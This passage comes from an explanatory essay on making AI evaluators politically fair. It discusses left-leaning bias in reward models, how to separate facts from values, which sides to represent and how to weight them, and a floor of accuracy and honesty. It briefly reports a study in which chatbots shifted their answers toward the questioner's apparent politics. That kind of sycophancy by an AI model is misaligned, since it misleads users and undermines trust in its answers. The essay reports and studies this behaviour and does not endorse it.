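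In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements got a higher average score than the right-leaning ones. This lean was usually stronger in larger models. Left-leaning statements scored higher on labor unions and energy, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the left lean. The first was political content in the training data, but it made up only about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean still appeared after they removed it. The second was that true statements and left-leaning statements happened to share a style, such as using fewer negative words. A simple model that sees only short runs of words showed a matching lean on one dataset, but not on the other three.

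So training on facts alone doesn't guarantee a politically neutral evaluator. The result doesn't mean that left-leaning statements are truer, because scientific facts alone can't establish the right level of taxation. The models' pretraining data also included a great deal of political text, and pretraining can leave lasting preferences, as it did in the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have worded one side's better. Training the same models to prefer false statements would be a useful check. If they still favored the left, the cause would have to be something other than learning to reward truth.

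More recent chatbots also lean left on political tests, but the result depends partly on the test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three tests. The models also adjusted their answers to the questioner's apparent politics, and did so far more when the questioner seemed conservative. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the lean may be an artifact of tests that force a model to agree or disagree, which rules out a balanced reply. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that most such studies measure which opinions a model seems to endorse, not whether politics distorts its reasoning about checkable claims.

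An evaluator could lean left even if every label in its training data is true, so conservatives could still have grounds to object to it. Recruiting labelers from both sides would help a developer notice the lean, but their approval scores wouldn't show whether it is a mistake.

### Who sorts values from facts

The obvious response to false balance is to use both sides' approval only for questions of value, as the PARETO study did. In the proposal for that research, *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) had planned to include factual questions too.

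Someone has to decide which questions are factual and which are about values. Whether rent control reduces construction is a factual question, and whether lower rents justify a drop in construction is a question of value. A user who asks "Does rent control work?" is asking both. A side that expects to lose on the evidence has a reason to call the question one of values, and the side that expects to win has a reason to call it settled. If the developer decides alone, it can take a question away from the panel by labeling it factual.

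Sorting individual claims, instead of whole questions, into settled and disputed would help. Experts from opposing sides could independently check each factual claim in an answer, and the developer would treat a claim as settled only if they agreed. Landlords and tenants would then judge what the answer emphasizes and leaves out. Professional fact-checkers often disagree, so some true claims would be labeled disputed, but that is probably less harmful than letting one company decide what is settled.

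### Who counts as a side

Fairness depends first on which sides the developer recognizes. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate opinions are political positions too. A panel of committed supporters and opponents of rent control therefore leaves out people with a moderate view, who may be the largest group.

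The clustering method that Stray's group suggests still lets the developer choose the number of sides. A like-minded group needs a third of the population to be guaranteed a place if there are three sides, and a fifth if there are five, so a view with 15% support isn't guaranteed a place in either case.

Raters can also be divided in ways that a model doesn't measure. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes model on 212.9 million ratings and found a second, largely independent dimension besides the left–right one that X uses. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, X published 71.5% of those that also barely divided raters on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may just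 have been less helpful. However, the one-dimensional model can't distinguish a mediocre note from one liked by people who trust institutions and rejected by others. A developer who recruits equal numbers of liberals and conservatives could miss the same division, especially if nearly everyone who signs up trusts institutions.

Recognizing too many sides causes a different problem, because maximin gives each side something close to a veto. In the last section's example, maximin chose reply Y, which set out both cases and scored 0.60 and 0.58. If a third side gives 0.30 to every substantive reply and 0.45 to the refusal, Y's lowest score falls to 0.30 while the refusal's stays at 0.40. The refusal then wins, although both original sides clearly prefer Y. Even a small fringe group can have this effect if the developer counts it as a side.

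### How many seats each side gets

When a developer pools the labels, the number of seats each side gets also matters. Seats in proportion to each side's share of the population suit a standard that affects everyone in roughly the same way. Suppose a city's chatbot answers questions about the budget, and 80% of residents want more spending on buses. An evenly split panel would give each opponent four times as much influence as each supporter, which is hard to justify. Definitions of neutrality often include a similar requirement. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had language models grade encyclopedia articles, and its instructions called for articles to present all significant views in fair proportion, without exaggerating fringe ones.

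Equal seats make more sense when two communities need to trust the same answer and neither will accept being outvoted. Azerbaijan has about three times as many people as Armenia, so if seats were proportional to population, Azerbaijanis could decide alone how a chatbot describes Nagorno-Karabakh, and Armenians would have no reason to trust the result.

The case for giving a group extra weight is strongest when the group is small and would suffer most of the harm from a bad standard. An evaluator that decides which jokes about wheelchair users are acceptable affects wheelchair users far more than anyone else, but a proportional panel of twelve would probably include none. Many of the moderators who composed juries for Gordon and colleagues reasoned this way. But people often disagree about who is most affected. On abortion, one side would give extra weight to pregnant women, and the other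 would say that the unborn child has the most at stake.

A developer with enough labels from each group can calculate the result under all three schemes. If an answer passes under all three, the choice of scheme doesn't affect its verdict, so the developer can concentrate on the answers where it does.

### People nobody recruited

Opposed groups can also agree on something at someone else's expense. Landlords and tenants might both approve of an answer that recommends rent subsidies without mentioning the cost. Both groups would benefit and taxpayers would pay, so neither group has much reason to point out the omission.

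Allen and colleagues raise a related worry about their own method, warning against letting majorities certify falsehoods about marginalized groups. American Democrats and Republicans are roughly equal in number, so neither heavily outweighs the other in a crowd's average. But a small ethnic minority could be outnumbered within both parties.

Sometimes people are missing from the process because they don't take part, even though they would be welcome. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Greek notes seem to be published less often because they attract too few raters, not because of the rule itself. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in the languages that the system reaches least.

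An AI developer could ask a small random sample of the public whether an answer that both sides accepted leaves out anyone it affects. Taxpayers could then object to the subsidy answer. Children and people who haven't yet moved to the city can't label anything, so someone would have to speak for them, and that advocate may have a separate agenda.

### When disagreement helps people find the truth

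*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) gives a philosophical account of what a developer can learn from people who disagree, and offers four reasons to value disagreement.

1. People from different backgrounds know different things and make different mistakes. They also tend to share information more thoroughly when they expect others to see things differently.
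2. Members of a marginalized group may have learned to recognize harms that outsiders miss.
3. Open disagreement pushes people to give reasons, look for evidence and examine the other side's case.
4. The fact that informed people disagree is itself a reason for less confidence in any one answer.

This also applies beyond matters of taste or politics. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of an evaluator who notices a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. A majority vote would discard her label, and the other evaluators' approval would be misleading.

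They also warn against treating membership in a demographic group as expertise. In their view, members gain the relevant insight by thinking about their situation together and resisting unfair treatment, and outsiders can sometimes gain it too. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups instead of just filling a quota.

This account offers only limited support for rewarding what both sides accept. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticize methods that look for agreement between people who never interact, because dissenters can't explain themselves. They would ask labelers for reasons as well as scores and, where possible, let them respond to each other. Allen and colleagues' results suggest that interaction isn't always necessary, because averaging independent ratings removes a lot of noise. Interaction matters more when one person has noticed something the others missed.

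Fazelpour and Fleisher also think the right balance depends on the evidence. If competing views are equally justified, an AI system should give them equal space. If there is a justified consensus, it should present views in proportion to avoid amplifying outliers. That would avoid Maitlis's problem, but someone has to decide when a consensus is justified, and the two sides may disagree about that too.

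### A floor that labelers can't vote away

Kazeev and Phan think some requirements should not depend on anyone's approval. They would train AI mainly to be competent, meaning it actually solves the user's problem, but always within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The model could write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but not invent a customer's testimonial. It may refuse if it can't help without breaking a limit. Labelers' preferences would count only once a response is competent and within these limits.

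Kazeev and Phan chose these four requirements because each can be tested by something other than popularity. Developers can compare a model's claims with reality, its advice with the results, and its statements with its internal probabilities. They define lawfulness as the predictable and impartial application of rules, which excludes helping with bribes even where bribery is common. In a survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe was never justifiable. A panel drawn from opposing parties there might approve of advice on how to pay one. Kazeev and Phan argue that negotiation among people with bad values can end up endorsing those values.

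They still see much legitimate disagreement above the floor, including over trade-offs between economic growth and conservation or between individual and family obligations. They want AI to present the range of reasonable views on these questions. Most disputes about rent control would be questions of this kind.

One objection is that an unelected group would be imposing its values. Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair process can still produce bad norms, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever the developer paid. Critics also say that the floor reflects one Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defense of it comes from some tradition, but reply that accuracy can still be checked against reality, whereas a view of gender roles can be compared only with other people's opinions.

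This defense works best for accuracy and less well for some of the values Kazeev and Phan most want to exclude. They object to AI that endorses hitting children, but they also report that corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a parent can defend it without lying. Ruling it out would require counting the harm to the child as a failure of competence, which means deciding which outcomes matter. But Kazeev and Phan treat a dispute over which outcome to pursue as a legitimate trade-off.

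The floor also can't determine whether an answer is politically fair, because two answers about rent control can both be accurate, honest and lawful while emphasizing very different things. A developer could combine the two approaches by removing answers that fail a factual check, then choosing among the rest by both sides' approval. In the vaccine example, this would remove the answer that calls the question open, even if both sides liked it equally. The developer could then look for the accurate answer that skeptics find most respectful. Kazeev and Phan would publish the floor with reasons for each requirement and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it, so labelers who disagree with a factual ruling could contest it with evidence but couldn't overturn it by vote.
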